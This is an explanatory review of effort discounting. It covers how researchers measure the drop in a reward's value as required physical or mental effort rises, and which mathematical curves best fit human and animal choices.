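# Effort discounting: how required effort lowers the value of rewards, in behaviour and in the brain

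## What effort discounting is and how it is measured

Effort discounting is the drop in a reward's value to a person or animal as the effort needed to get it increases. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists measure it by offering people, rats and mice rewards that require different amounts of work and recording which offers they accept. The work can be physical, such as squeezing a handle or climbing a barrier, or mental, such as keeping a run of letters in memory. Much of the interest comes from medicine, because an unusual reluctance to work for rewards is common in depression, Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia.

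Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, describe a choice between two restaurants that are both 15 minutes' walk away and charge the same for lunch. One serves a delicious lunch but is up a steep hill, while the other serves an average lunch and is on the flat. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a diner would value the delicious lunch at £15 without the climb and the average one at £10. The climb lowers the value of the delicious lunch by £3, so it is still worth £12 to her and she chooses it. A friend with the same tastes hates hills, and for him the climb lowers the value by £7, to £8, so he chooses the average lunch.

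The £12 and the £8 are subjective values. The subjective value (SV) of an option is what it is worth to the chooser after allowing for its drawbacks, such as effort. The discount rate, k, measures how steeply effort lowers value for one person. In the simplest formula, SV = M − kE, where M is the reward and E the effort. If the hill counts as 10 units of effort, the diner's k is 0.3 and her friend's is 0.7. Researchers have proposed several rival formulas, and this report uses the linear one here only to keep the arithmetic easy.

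### One trial, step by step

Experimenters cannot measure k directly, so they infer it from people's choices. Many human studies use a handgrip that records force. In one such study, *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* (Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues, 2015), healthy young adults each made 200 choices.

Each session began with calibration. The participant squeezed as hard as possible with each hand for three seconds. A person's strongest possible squeeze is called their maximum voluntary contraction, or MVC, and the experimenters set every later effort level as a share of it. Without this step, the same force could be easy for a rock climber and impossible for someone frail, and a difference between their choices would be poor evidence of how much either of them minds effort. However, a participant who squeezes half-heartedly during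 calibration gets easy levels for the rest of the session. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, the experimenters therefore gave verbal encouragement over three squeezes, and on the later ones they drew a target line on the screen at 105% or 110% of the previous best.

Participants then practised grips across the whole range of force, so that they knew how each level felt. Next, they chose between two options shown side by side, each with a number for the money (up to 75 pence) and a bar whose height showed the force required. One option paid more but required more force. Participants had five seconds to choose by briefly squeezing the grip on the matching side.

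On an unpredictable 30% of trials, participants had to grip at the chosen force for 12 seconds while a thermometer-like display gave live feedback. They earned the money only if they kept to the required force for at least 80% of that time. On all other trials, the words "no force" appeared and their winnings did not change. Participants could not tell when choosing whether they would have to grip, so they had reason to treat every choice as real even though they carried out only some of them.

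### Other ways to pose the choice

Many studies offer one option instead of two, and the participant accepts or declines it. In the Apple Gathering Task, the participant sees a cartoon apple tree with a bar on the trunk that marks the force needed to win the apples. Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, combined six rewards, from 1 to 15 apples at a penny each, with six forces, from 10% to 80% of maximum voluntary contraction, and presented each of the 36 combinations five times. Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, used a smaller grid of four rewards by four forces and a longer, three-second hold. Because reward and effort vary separately, a grid like this can distinguish someone who declines small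 rewards even when the force is low from someone who declines high forces even when the reward is large, even if both decline equally often.

Experimenters often hold one of the two options constant. In *Heightened effort discounting is a common feature of both apathy and fatigue*, for instance, people chose between a fixed low-effort, low-reward baseline and a harder offer that varied. A constant option also helps experimenters find an indifference point, the pair of offers between which a person picks each half the time. In their second experiment, Klein-Flügge and colleagues offered participants 40p for no effort or a varying sum for a grip at one of six forces. When a participant refused the grip, the sum went up the next time that force appeared, and when the participant accepted, it went down. The experimenters ran one of these procedures, called staircases, for each force and shuffled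 the trials together, and no participant worked out the rule. If the staircase for a middling grip settles at 50p, the participant values 50p with the grip as much as 40p without it, so the SV of that offer is 40p.

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, applied the same method to mental effort. Their task was the N-back, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. After practising every level, participants chose between repeating a hard level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. The smaller amount started at $1 and rose or fell after each choice, with each change half the size of the last, so six choices brought it within a couple of cents of the indifference point. On average, younger adults valued the $2 offer for the 4-back at $0.98, meaning they would have given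 up $1.02 to do the 1-back instead.

Because the offer for the 1-back cannot exceed $2, this design cannot distinguish people who would choose the harder task at equal pay from people who are indifferent to the effort. *Domain-general cognitive motivation*, a later study with the same kind of task, starts both options at the same pay and then adjusts the amount for whichever task the participant picks, so it can also detect a preference for effort.

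*Worth the 'EEfRT'?* (Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues, 2009) introduced the Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task (EEfRT, pronounced "effort") to study anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure. On each trial the participant chooses between an easy task, 30 button presses in 7 seconds with the index finger of the preferred hand, and a hard one, 100 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand. A win pays $1.00 on the easy task and between $1.24 and $4.30 on the hard one. The screen shows the chance of winning on that trial, which is 12%, 50% or 88% and is the same for both tasks. Participants play as many trials as they can in 20 minutes. The usual score is the share of trials on which they choose the hard task.

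Treadway and colleagues adapted the EEfRT from work on rats, and two of the animal tasks recur throughout the literature. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) describes both. In the T-maze, one arm holds four food pellets behind a barrier that the rat has to climb, and the other holds two pellets with no barrier. In one control test, the barrier is removed and rats mostly choose the four pellets, so they can tell the larger meal from the smaller. In the other, the barrier is back and the second arm is empty, so an experimenter can see whether a rat that had stopped climbing is unable to climb or just unwilling when an easier meal is nearby.

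In the lever-pressing task, a rat can press a lever five times for a pellet it likes or eat ordinary laboratory chow that is freely available in the chamber. Trained rats normally get most of their food by pressing. Feeding them beforehand reduces both pressing and chow eating. A rat that presses less but eats more chow is therefore still hungry and has become less willing to work. In a variant, the number of presses required per pellet keeps rising until the rat stops pressing and eats the chow.

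### From subjective value to a choice

People do not always pick the option they value more. Offered the same pair twice, they may choose differently, most of all when the two options are close. Klein-Flügge and colleagues, like many others in the field, handle this with the softmax rule, a formula that turns a difference in subjective value into a probability of choice:

P(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (SV1 − SV2)))

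β (beta) measures choice consistency, or how closely choices follow subjective value. Low values mean noisy choices. Suppose a person can choose 60p for a hard grip, where the effort lowers the value by 20p, or 40p for a light grip, where it lowers the value by 5p. The subjective values are 40p and 35p, a difference of 5p. With β at 0.2 per penny, the exponent is −1 and the probability of choosing the hard grip is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. With β at 1 it is over 99%, and with β at 0.05 it is 56%. When the two subjective values are equal, the probability is 50% whatever β is, which is the indifference point. β depends on the unit of reward (0.2 per penny is 20 per pound), so comparing it between studies takes some care.

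To estimate k and β for one person, a computer searches for the pair of values that makes the person's recorded choices most probable, usually with some prior assumption about which values are plausible. This requires the person to choose a mixture of easier and harder options. Klein-Flügge and colleagues excluded three of the 28 people they recruited because they took the easier option on five or fewer of their 200 trials. The exclusion was probably unavoidable, since the choices of a person who takes nearly every hard offer show only that the effort lowered the offers' value by less than the extra money raised it. But it means that the averages leave out the people who seemed to mind effort least.

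### Delay, risk and fatigue

Refusing a harder option is evidence of effort discounting only if the effort was the reason for the refusal. Harder work usually takes longer, and people and animals also discount delayed rewards. Lopez-Cruz, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *Refining the study of decision-making in animals*, trained mice to touch a screen up to 18 times for a large helping of milkshake or once for a small one. The 18 touches took about 19 seconds and the single touch a quarter of a second, so a mouse that chose the small helping might have been avoiding the work or the wait. One remedy is to add a matching wait after the easy choice. The researchers also built a task where either reward takes a single touch, but the target for the large one is higher on the screen and the mouse has to rear up to reach it.

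In many tasks with repeated presses, the number required for the large reward changes from block to block while the lever or target looks the same, so the animal has to remember the current number. Some of these tasks show no discounting when the blocks run from hard to easy. When effort is varied through the height of a target, the mouse doesn't have to remember the requirement because it can see how high the target is.

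Studies in humans mostly keep time constant across options. In Klein-Flügge and colleagues' study, every grip lasted 12 seconds, whatever the force, and participants in the second experiment who took the free 40p also waited 12 seconds on the trials that counted. Le Heron and colleagues made people wait as long after declining as the squeeze would have taken. In Valton and colleagues' study, participants who declined went on to the next offer, so each refusal shortened the session by a few seconds. The resulting bias is probably small, but its effect on choices looks the same as a dislike of effort.

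In the EEfRT the problem is worse. Treadway and colleagues allow about 15 seconds for an easy trial and 30 for a hard one, and the task ends after 20 minutes. In versions that pay out a share of the total winnings, a hard choice therefore earns more per minute only when it offers more than twice the easy reward. A player who turns down $1.80 may dislike the button pressing, or may have worked out that easy trials earn more per minute. *Examining the reliability and validity of two versions of the Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task* (Ohmann, Kuper and Wacker, 2022) reports that at least some players choose strategically in this way. A person's share of hard choices is stable from one half of a session to the other, but a stable score can still reflect both dislike of effort and strategy.

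When people sometimes fail at the hardest levels, they may turn those levels down to avoid the risk of failing rather than the effort. Klein-Flügge and colleagues set their top level at 80% of MVC, and participants managed 97% of the grips. In *Computational modelling reveals distinct patterns of cognitive and physical motivation*, participants succeeded on over 95% of training trials, and effort and reward predicted their choices, but success rates at each level did not. Valton and colleagues report success above 80% at their hardest level, which leaves some room for risk to affect choices. Errors are unavoidable in mental tasks, since people do worse on the 4-back than on the 1-back. Westbrook and colleagues therefore paid participants for keeping up their effort, whatever their accuracy, and checked that harder levels still lost value after allowing for performance.

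The EEfRT deliberately makes every reward uncertain, and Valton and colleagues object that a dislike of risk can therefore be mistaken for a dislike of effort. They also point out that the hard task always pays more, so a person who rarely picks it may care little about money or a lot about effort, and the score does not distinguish the two. Finally, they object that experimenters usually do not calibrate the required number of presses to the individual. However, Ohmann and colleagues measured how fast 120 healthy young adults could press and found that speed did not predict how often they chose the hard option. Patients with slowed movements could well be different.

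Fatigue also complicates measurement. Massar, Csathó and Van der Linden (2018), in *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making*, describe it as a loss of both capacity and willingness, so a refusal late in a session may come from tired muscles or from a k that has risen since the start. Experimenters usually limit fatigue by requiring only some of the grips. Le Heron and colleagues excused participants from a quarter of the squeezes they had accepted, switched between hands at random and let people rest between blocks. Requiring only some of the grips seems to have worked in Klein-Flügge and colleagues' first experiment, where participants chose the harder option on 53% of trials in the first half and 56% in the second.

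The EEfRT has no such protection, because players carry out every choice. Treadway and colleagues were reassured that everyone completed at least 96% of trials, but that shows only that people could still do the pressing. In both of Ohmann and colleagues' samples, players chose the hard task less often as the trials went on. They may have been tiring, or they may have been learning to allow for the time limit.

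Another option, described in *The Impact of Cognitive and Physical Effort Exertion on Physical Effort Decisions*, is to have people make all their decisions first and carry out a selection of them afterwards, which keeps exertion out of the choice phase. Klein-Flügge and colleagues considered drawing a single choice at the end but decided against it, arguing that most people would always take the larger sum if they knew they faced only one grip and could manage it. Similarly, when their pilot tests used grips much shorter than 12 seconds, participants often ignored the effort and chose the larger sum.

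## Which curve fits: linear, hyperbolic, parabolic or sigmoidal

In the linear formula SV = M − kE, every extra unit of effort lowers the value of a reward by the same amount. For the diner facing the steep hill, the last ten metres of the climb would lower the value of lunch by exactly as much as the first ten. Few people would expect that, but they might disagree about what happens instead. Perhaps the climb hardly matters until it becomes tiring. Value then falls slowly at low effort and faster at high effort, so the curve of value against effort is concave. Or perhaps the main nuisance is having to climb at all, and a bit more slope makes little difference after that. Value then falls fastest at low effort and flattens out, so the curve is convex.

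Many researchers started from a convex curve because it fits delay discounting, the drop in a reward's value as the wait for it gets longer. An extra week matters a lot when the reward is due tomorrow and hardly at all when it is due next year. For squeezing a handle, the evidence now fairly clearly favours a concave curve, at least over the forces that people can reliably manage. It is less clear what shape the curve takes close to a person's limit, or whether effort subtracts a fixed amount from a reward's value or removes a share of it.

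### The formulas

M, E and k mean the same as in the linear formula, and E is usually scaled so that 1 is the hardest level in the experiment. The constant e is about 2.718.

| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, subtracting | SV = M − kE | straight |
| Linear, scaling | SV = M(1 − kE) | straight |
| Hyperbolic | SV = M / (1 + kE) | convex |
| Exponential | SV = M × e^(−kE) | convex |
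| Parabolic | SV = M − kE² | concave |
| Power function | SV = M − kE^s | concave if s is above 1, convex if s is below 1 |
| Sigmoidal | see below | concave, then convex |

The power function has two free parameters, k and the exponent s. It includes the subtractive linear model (s = 1) and the parabolic model (s = 2) as special cases, so it can never fit the same data worse than either of them. A fair comparison must therefore penalise it for the extra parameter.

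Klein-Flügge and colleagues built the sigmoidal formula for their own study. They started with an S-shaped loss, 1/(1 + e^(−k(E − p))), which climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 and is steepest at a turning point p. This loss is slightly above zero even when there is no effort, so they subtracted its value at E = 0. They then rescaled the result so that at very high effort the loss approaches the whole reward and no more:

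SV = M × [1 − (1/(1 + e^(−k(E − p))) − 1/(1 + e^(kp))) × (1 + e^(−kp))]

With k = 10 and p = 0.7, close to the participants' averages, a reward of 10 is still worth 9.5 at an effort of 0.4, but 2.7 at 0.8 and 0.5 at full effort. Nearly all the loss comes in the middle and upper part of the effort range, and the curve flattens again near full effort.

Some authors plot the cost of effort instead of the value that remains, which flips the curve. In *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, for example, "convex" describes a cost that rises faster and faster, which corresponds to a concave value curve.

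### One reward and three curves

Suppose three people each value a reward of 10 at 5 when it requires full effort. The first person's curve is linear (the scaling version, k = 0.5), the second's is hyperbolic (k = 1) and the third's is parabolic (k = 5). These numbers are invented.

| Effort | Linear | Hyperbolic | Parabolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 8.33 | 9.8 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 7.14 | 9.2 |
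| 0.6 | 7 | 6.25 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 5.56 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, with the reward doubled to 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The three values of k differ by a factor of ten even though the reward loses half its value at full effort for all three people, so a k from one formula can't be compared with a k from another. If an experimenter offers them 10 for an effort of 0.6 or 7.5 for no effort, the person with the parabolic curve chooses the 10 and the other two choose the 7.5. The curves differ most in the middle of the range and meet at both ends, so an experiment that offered only no effort and full effort could not distinguish these people.

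The last row shows that the formulas also differ in how value changes with the size of the reward. The linear and hyperbolic formulas are multiplicative, meaning that a given effort removes a fixed share of the reward, so doubling the reward doubles what is left. The parabolic formula is additive, so the effort in that row takes 5 units off any reward and leaves a reward of 20 worth 15.

A curve's shape is independent of whether effort subtracts from the reward or scales it. The subtracting line, SV = 10 − 5E, would give the same linear column as the scaling line for a reward of 10, and the two would differ only for other rewards. A researcher could also write a parabola that scales, SV = M(1 − kE²). But in the standard formulas, the usual convex curves scale and the usual concave ones subtract. A parabola could therefore fit better than a hyperbola either because it is concave or because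 it subtracts.

### Evidence from handgrips

Hartmann (2013), in *Parabolic discounting of monetary rewards by physical effort*, compared linear, hyperbolic and parabolic curves for 24 people, who chose between money for no effort and money for squeezing a handgrip. Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski (2017) report, in *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes*, that the parabola accounted for over 99% of the variance in the group's median subjective values, compared with 93% for the straight line and 87% for the hyperbola. The parabola also fit best for 18 of the 24 individuals, the line for five and the hyperbola for one.

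The individual comparison is weaker than it looks because it used the k fitted to the whole group for every participant, so someone with an unusual k could have been matched to the wrong curve. A high percentage of variance explained is also weak evidence for a particular curve, because almost any smoothly falling curve will explain most of the variance in a few smoothly falling medians. Sugiwaka and Okouchi had earlier fitted a hyperbola to effort choices, without testing a rival curve, and it accounted for 88% of the variance, but Hartmann's hyperbola did about as well and still came last among the curves compared.

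Klein-Flügge and colleagues designed a harder test. Before the experiment, they simulated people with hyperbolic, linear and concave curves and picked pairs of offers on which the simulated people would choose differently. The 23 participants whose data they analysed made the 200 choices about grips on one day. On another day they made the same choices, but the bar showed a delay of up to 75 weeks and the sums were in pounds instead of pence.

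The researchers compared the formulas using Bayesian model comparison, which scores each formula by how probable it makes a person's actual choices, minus a penalty that grows as its parameters move further from the researchers' starting assumptions. For effort, the average score was −95.3 for the sigmoid and −130.6 for the hyperbola, a difference of 35.3 in the sigmoid's favour. By convention, a difference above 5 counts as very strong evidence. The sigmoid's penalty was about 4 points larger because of its extra parameter, but its better fit to the choices added about 39 points.

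The sigmoid predicted 84% of choices correctly, modestly more than the hyperbola's 77%, but many choices are easy and any sensible formula gets them right. On the pairs that best separated the two formulas, where both grips were light or both were hard, the sigmoid predicted 82% correctly and the hyperbola 69%.

For delay, the hyperbola fit better, but only by 2.8 points on average, and the two formulas predicted equally many choices, 71%. The sigmoid can be concave or convex depending on its turning point, and its fitted shapes show the difference between effort and delay much more clearly. In 17 of the 23 people, the turning point for effort was above 0.5, so most of the curve was concave. For delay, it was below 0.3 in 17 of the 23, so most of the curve was convex.

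Showing delays as a bar may have affected the results, because a bar represents force more naturally than weeks. The experimenters had 14 of the participants repeat the delay task with the delays given in words. The hyperbola then predicted 86% of choices, up from 72%, and still outperformed the sigmoid.

Their second experiment tested the shape of the curve without fitting a formula. Staircases gave an indifference point at each of six grip forces for each of 14 people, first against 40p and later against £2, both offered for no effort. The experimenters drew a straight line from full value at no effort to the value at the hardest grip, then counted how many of the other five points lay above it. Ten of the 14 people had at least three points above the line, as expected from a concave curve.

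They also ruled out two mundane explanations. People value each extra pound a little less than the last, and they tend to squeeze slightly harder than they need to, especially at high forces. The curve stayed concave when the researchers replaced M with M^0.8 to allow for the first, and used the force people actually produced to allow for the second.

Several later groups have found much the same. Chong, Apps and colleagues (2017), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs*, compared 36 models and found that a parabola described physical effort best. Their hardest grip was only 33% of maximum voluntary contraction, so the concave shape does not depend on including forces close to the limit. In the same people, a hyperbola fitted mental effort better. *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects* compared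 linear, quadratic and exponential costs, and the quadratic fitted best.

*A common alteration in effort-based decision-making* (Mehrhof and Nord, 2025) has the largest sample, 958 people who earned points online by clicking a mouse. Of the nine models compared, the best used a parabolic curve. Higher effort levels required both faster and longer clicking, so the curve is parabolic in the number of the level, from lowest to highest of four, and not in any one physical quantity. This limitation applies to all of these comparisons to some degree, because a curve's shape depends on how effort is measured. The claim that effort discounting is concave is clearest when effort is measured as force and duration is held constant.

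Many researchers now use the parabola without testing it against other curves. *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, for instance, assumes it based on earlier studies. That is reasonable for grip tasks, but studies that assume the parabola add no new evidence about the shape.

### The contrast with waiting

Participants in Klein-Flügge and colleagues' study felt the grips immediately, but the delays were weeks long and participants did not wait through them in the laboratory. Some of the difference between effort and delay might therefore come from how people experience them, rather than from effort and delay themselves.

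*Effort and time costs influence motivational asymmetries in self-benefitting vs pro-environmental decisions* (Todorova, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a like-for-like comparison. Its 74 participants chose between one credit for nothing and two to ten credits that they had to earn, in one task by squeezing at 40% to 80% of their maximum grip and in the other by waiting with nothing to do. The experimenters set the waits, which ranged from 3 to 27 seconds, for each person so that the shortest was about as unwelcome as the lightest grip and the longest about as unwelcome as the hardest. Of the linear, parabolic and hyperbolic curves fitted to both tasks, the parabola fitted best for effort and the hyperbola for waiting.

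The result for waiting is the less certain of the two, because about 40% of participants chose to wait on more than 95% of trials. Their choices provide very little information about the shape of the curve.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who dislike effort also dislike waiting. Klein-Flügge and colleagues found no correlation between effort and delay discount rates, but with 23 people they could easily have missed a moderate one. Todorova and colleagues found a weak positive rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. These results suggest that the two tendencies overlap a little, and that a person's patience is a poor guide to how hard they will work.

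### Why a concave curve makes sense for force

Klein-Flügge and colleagues had reason to expect a concave curve before they collected data. Earlier experiments had shown that people are bad at telling light forces apart, and that the felt effort of a grip rises as a power of the actual force.

With an exponent of 2, for example, going from 10% to 20% of maximum raises felt effort by 0.03 (from 0.01 to 0.04), while going from 70% to 80% raises it by 0.15 (from 0.49 to 0.64), five times as much. If a reward loses value in proportion to felt effort, its subjective value is M − kE², which is the parabola. Other exponents above 1 give the more general power function, which is also concave. An exponent below 1 would give a convex curve, so the argument depends on the exponent being above 1 as well as on the power law.

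The shape of the discount curve may also have a physical basis. Klein-Flügge and colleagues point out that the firing rates of a muscle's motor units change little at low force and more as the force rises, but they note that nobody has yet linked the curve's shape to these measurements.

The argument is about force, so it gives no reason to expect the same curve when effort means more repetitions of an easy movement or harder mental work. It also leaves out any levelling-off near the limit, since a power function keeps getting steeper.

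### Why some studies find other curves

The result that fits a simple parabola least well comes from Białaszek and colleagues, who gave 114 people a paper questionnaire about imaginary offers. Participants first squeezed a gripping device 20 times and did five sums, to learn what the effort was like. They then chose between a smaller amount now with no effort and a larger amount in 30 minutes, during which they would have to squeeze the device 30 to 150 times or do 30 to 150 sums. The larger amount was 80, 400 or 3,000 Polish złoty, the last worth roughly $1,000.

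Białaszek and colleagues fitted seven formulas: the hyperbolic, exponential, parabolic and power curves, and three two-parameter variants of the hyperbola and exponential. The power function fitted best overall. For physical effort, it accounted for 92% of the variance in the typical person's answers, compared with 69% for the hyperbola. They conclude that effort discounting is concave and differs from delay discounting.

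The first half of that conclusion overstates their results. The parabola, which can only be concave, accounted for 55% of the variance in the typical person's answers about physical effort, less than the hyperbola did. A power function is convex when its exponent is below 1, and the median exponent was 0.74 for the smallest reward and 0.85 for the middle one. It was above 1 only for the largest reward, at 1.24.

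The researchers reply that the distribution is skewed and that the mean exponents are all above 1. But the mean is above 1 because some people had very large exponents, and the median still implies that at least half of the fitted curves were convex for the two smaller rewards. The data seem to show a mixture of people with quite different curves, and the power function fits well because it can take all of those shapes. The curves fitted to the group's median answers look concave in almost every condition, which illustrates how a group curve can hide differences between individuals.

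In the study by Białaszek and colleagues, the best-fitting formula depended heavily on the penalty for extra parameters. They used two standard scores, AICc and BIC, which both reward a close fit and penalise each parameter. With five effort levels, the second parameter adds a penalty of about 6.7 points on AICc but only 1.6 on BIC. For the same physical-effort data, the power function was the best description for 64 of the 114 people by BIC but only 23 by AICc, behind the parabola (35) and the exponential (31).

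Five points per curve are not many for telling apart formulas that all start high and end low. In *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* (Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues, 2023), 23 students in Mexico City answered questions about imagined walking for money, then answered them again two and four weeks later. In the first two sessions, the power function and a two-parameter hyperbola fitted the median answers about equally well. In the third, the power function fitted less well, and the plain hyperbola was nearly as good as the best formula. It seems unlikely that the way the students discounted walking changed within a month, so comparisons based on five medians are probably too fragile to settle which formula is right.

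Białaszek and colleagues asked people about hypothetical effort, such as squeezing a gripper 150 times for $1,000. That is a very good deal, and 71% of respondents did not discount at all in at least one of the conditions with the least effort. Hypothetical questions let researchers ask about large sums, but respondents have to guess how the 150th squeeze would feel.

Time may help explain why two studies found differently shaped curves. Escobar and colleagues asked students to imagine walking for between 10 minutes and two hours, so more effort also meant more time, and by eye their curves look convex. Białaszek and colleagues' group curves were mostly concave, and in their questionnaire the larger sum always came after 30 minutes, however many squeezes it required. Escobar and colleagues suggest that the shape may depend on whether effort means more force or more responses, but that can't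 be the full explanation, because Białaszek and colleagues also varied the number of responses.

Time may also explain why some researchers have found linear discounting with repeated lever presses, where more work means a longer wait. Klein-Flügge and colleagues suggest that a convex loss from waiting and a concave loss from effort could add up to a nearly straight line. Researchers could test this by adding a wait after the easy option so that both options take the same time.

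Some of the older support for a hyperbola comes from comparisons that did not include a concave curve. *Is Working More Costly than Waiting in Monkeys?* measured how often monkeys made errors, which goes up as a reward becomes less attractive. Errors rose linearly with the amount of work. If errors are inversely proportional to value, a hyperbola predicts this linear rise, because the inverse of M/(1 + kE) is linear in E. The hyperbola also fit better than an exponential, but an exponential is convex too.

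### Does the curve level off near the limit?

Klein-Flügge and colleagues gave their curve a turning point because they thought that efforts far beyond a person's ability should all look much the same. If you cannot lift 200 kilos, it hardly matters whether the weight is 200 or 250. Their data give some support for a turning point. When they expressed the indifference points from the second experiment as shares of the reward, about half the participants had a turning point within the range tested. The sigmoid also fitted the first experiment slightly better than a power function with the same number of parameters.

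But the differences between the concave curves were small. The parabola, the power function and the sigmoid all fit much better than the hyperbola, but the choices were designed to separate concave from convex curves, not to tell the concave curves apart. The sigmoid's levelling-off should also appear mostly above 80% of maximum grip force, the hardest level in the first experiment. Klein-Flügge and colleagues suggest making the task harder without making it riskier, for example by having people use both hands.

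Other data suggest different curves. *What makes a reach movement effortful?* reports Burke and colleagues' finding that the value lost to gripping rises sharply as the grip approaches maximum force, rather than levelling off. In *Worth the work?* (Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz, 2023), two monkeys moved a joystick against a magnetic brake for juice. One was fairly indifferent to the lighter loads and disliked the heavier ones, consistent with a parabola. The other, smaller monkey minded the light loads more but treated the two heaviest almost alike.

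Białaszek and colleagues object to any curve that never reaches zero, such as a hyperbola or an exponential, because it implies that a reward keeps some value however hard the work. That is reasonable for delay, since money in ten years is better than no money. But people do turn down rewards because the work is too hard, even when the alternative is nothing. In the invented example above, the person with the parabolic curve values a reward of 3 at −2 when it requires full effort, and would refuse it. The person with the hyperbolic curve values it at 1.5 and would accept. The sigmoid has the same problem as the hyperbola, because it also approaches zero without reaching it.

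Klein-Flügge and colleagues accept that subjective value may become negative, and that people might even pay to avoid a hard enough grip. Their experiments could not show this because participants always chose between two options that paid something. They expect a better formula would go below zero and still level off. To test this, an experimenter would need to offer small rewards for very hard work and let people refuse.

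### Does effort subtract or scale?

If a given effort subtracts a fixed amount from a reward's value, the sum lost should be the same for every reward size, whereas if it scales the value down, the share lost should be the same. Białaszek and colleagues used three reward sizes, which allows a rough check. According to the power functions they fitted to the median answers, 150 squeezes lowered the value of 80 złoty by about 40% (32 złoty), of 400 złoty by about 19% (74 złoty) and of 3,000 złoty by about 9% (270 złoty). As the reward grew, the share lost fell and the sum lost rose, so neither simple rule holds.

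Klein-Flügge and colleagues found the same tendency with real grip effort: effort removed a smaller share of the value when the no-effort alternative was £2 than when it was 40p. This argues against a multiplicative model with a single k but does not establish an additive one, and they leave the question open. The £2 block also always came second, so practice may have contributed.

The falling value of extra money could explain part of this pattern. If effort subtracts a fixed amount of satisfaction, it takes more złoty to make up that amount when the reward is larger. Using the M^0.8 curve that Klein-Flügge and colleagues take as typical, a cost of 32 złoty out of 80 would become 46 out of 400 and 69 out of 3,000. The złoty costs rise with the reward, but they are well short of 74 and 270. Either the value of extra money falls faster than this curve implies, or the cost of effort does grow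 with the reward. Since the questionnaire offers were imaginary, people may also have thought partly in percentages.

Burrell and colleagues used choices where only the juice differed to estimate how much monkeys valued juice, and choices where only the effort differed to estimate how much they disliked effort. They then used these estimates to predict choices where both differed. Subtracting the dislike of effort from the value of the juice predicted these choices better than scaling the juice's value by a hyperbolic or exponential function of effort.

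This is a good design because the formula has to predict choices that weren't used to fit it. However, the subtracting model used a cost curve fitted freely to each monkey, while the scaling models had to be convex. Some of the subtracting model's advantage could therefore come from having the right shape. A scaling model with an equally flexible curve would have been a fairer comparison.

People's choices about movements also tend to favour subtraction. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* measured effort as the energy a movement used, calculated from the air that participants breathed out. A model that subtracted effort costs from reward did better than a hyperbolic one for 17 of 20 people. The same objection applies, since the hyperbolic model was again convex.

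*Effort cost of harvest affects decisions and movement vigor of marmosets* gives an argument that doesn't depend on fitting curves to choices. Animals move faster towards larger rewards, and a purely multiplicative model cannot explain why. Suppose a reward keeps 70% of its value after a slow movement and 60% after a fast one, which takes more effort. The slow movement is then better whatever the size of the reward, because doubling the reward doubles both values.

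Now suppose that waiting removes a share of the reward but effort subtracts a fixed amount. A slow movement preserves 80% of the reward, and its effort subtracts 1 unit of value. A fast movement preserves 95%, and its effort subtracts 3. For a reward of 10, the slow movement is worth 7 and the fast one 6.5. For a reward of 20, they are worth 15 and 16, so the animal should speed up. The numbers are invented, but larger rewards favour faster movement whenever delay and effort act in these two ways. Without the loss from waiting, the slow movement would be better at every reward size.

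This is probably the best reason to prefer an additive model, although it concerns how fast animals move, not which offers they accept. For choices between grips, the evidence does not yet show whether effort subtracts from a reward's value or scales it. Klein-Flügge and colleagues tested a sigmoid that scales value and a parabola that subtracts from it, and the two fitted almost equally well. This suggests that the curves beat the hyperbola in their study because of their concave shape. To test subtraction, Klein-Flügge and colleagues propose keeping the effortful offer constant and varying the effortless one. Doing this at several reward sizes, and comparing subtracting and scaling versions of the same concave curve, would show whether a given effort removes a fixed amount of value or a fixed proportion.

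## How the cost depends on the kind of effort and the situation

The curves compared so far all plot value against E, which in grip studies is usually force as a share of the person's maximum. Force is easy to measure, but someone who turns down a hard grip may mind how long it lasts or how much energy it uses as much as its force. The cost also depends on whether the work is mental or physical, who gets the reward, when the work is due and whether it is already done.

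### Force, time and distance

In *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, people moved a robot handle that pushed back against them. On each trial they tried two movements and then repeated whichever they found less effortful, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Because the task involved no money, the researchers did not have to assume anything about how people value it. A staircase procedure adjusted the force of one movement until the person found the two equally effortful.

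Distance had no detectable effect on how effortful a movement felt when both movements took the same time. Moving the handle 20 cm against a force of 6 newtons, roughly the weight of 600 grams, felt no more effortful than moving it 12 cm against the same force. Duration had a large effect. A movement lasting between 1.3 and 2 seconds against 5 newtons felt as effortful as one lasting less than 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons. The researchers added waiting time after shorter movements, so choosing a shorter movement did not end the trial sooner.

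Force times distance, the physical work done on the handle, is clearly the wrong measure of effort here. Force times time is closer but gives duration too much weight. It predicts that people will accept only half the force when a movement takes twice as long, but the actual fall was smaller. Force squared times time predicts a smaller fall, of about 30%.

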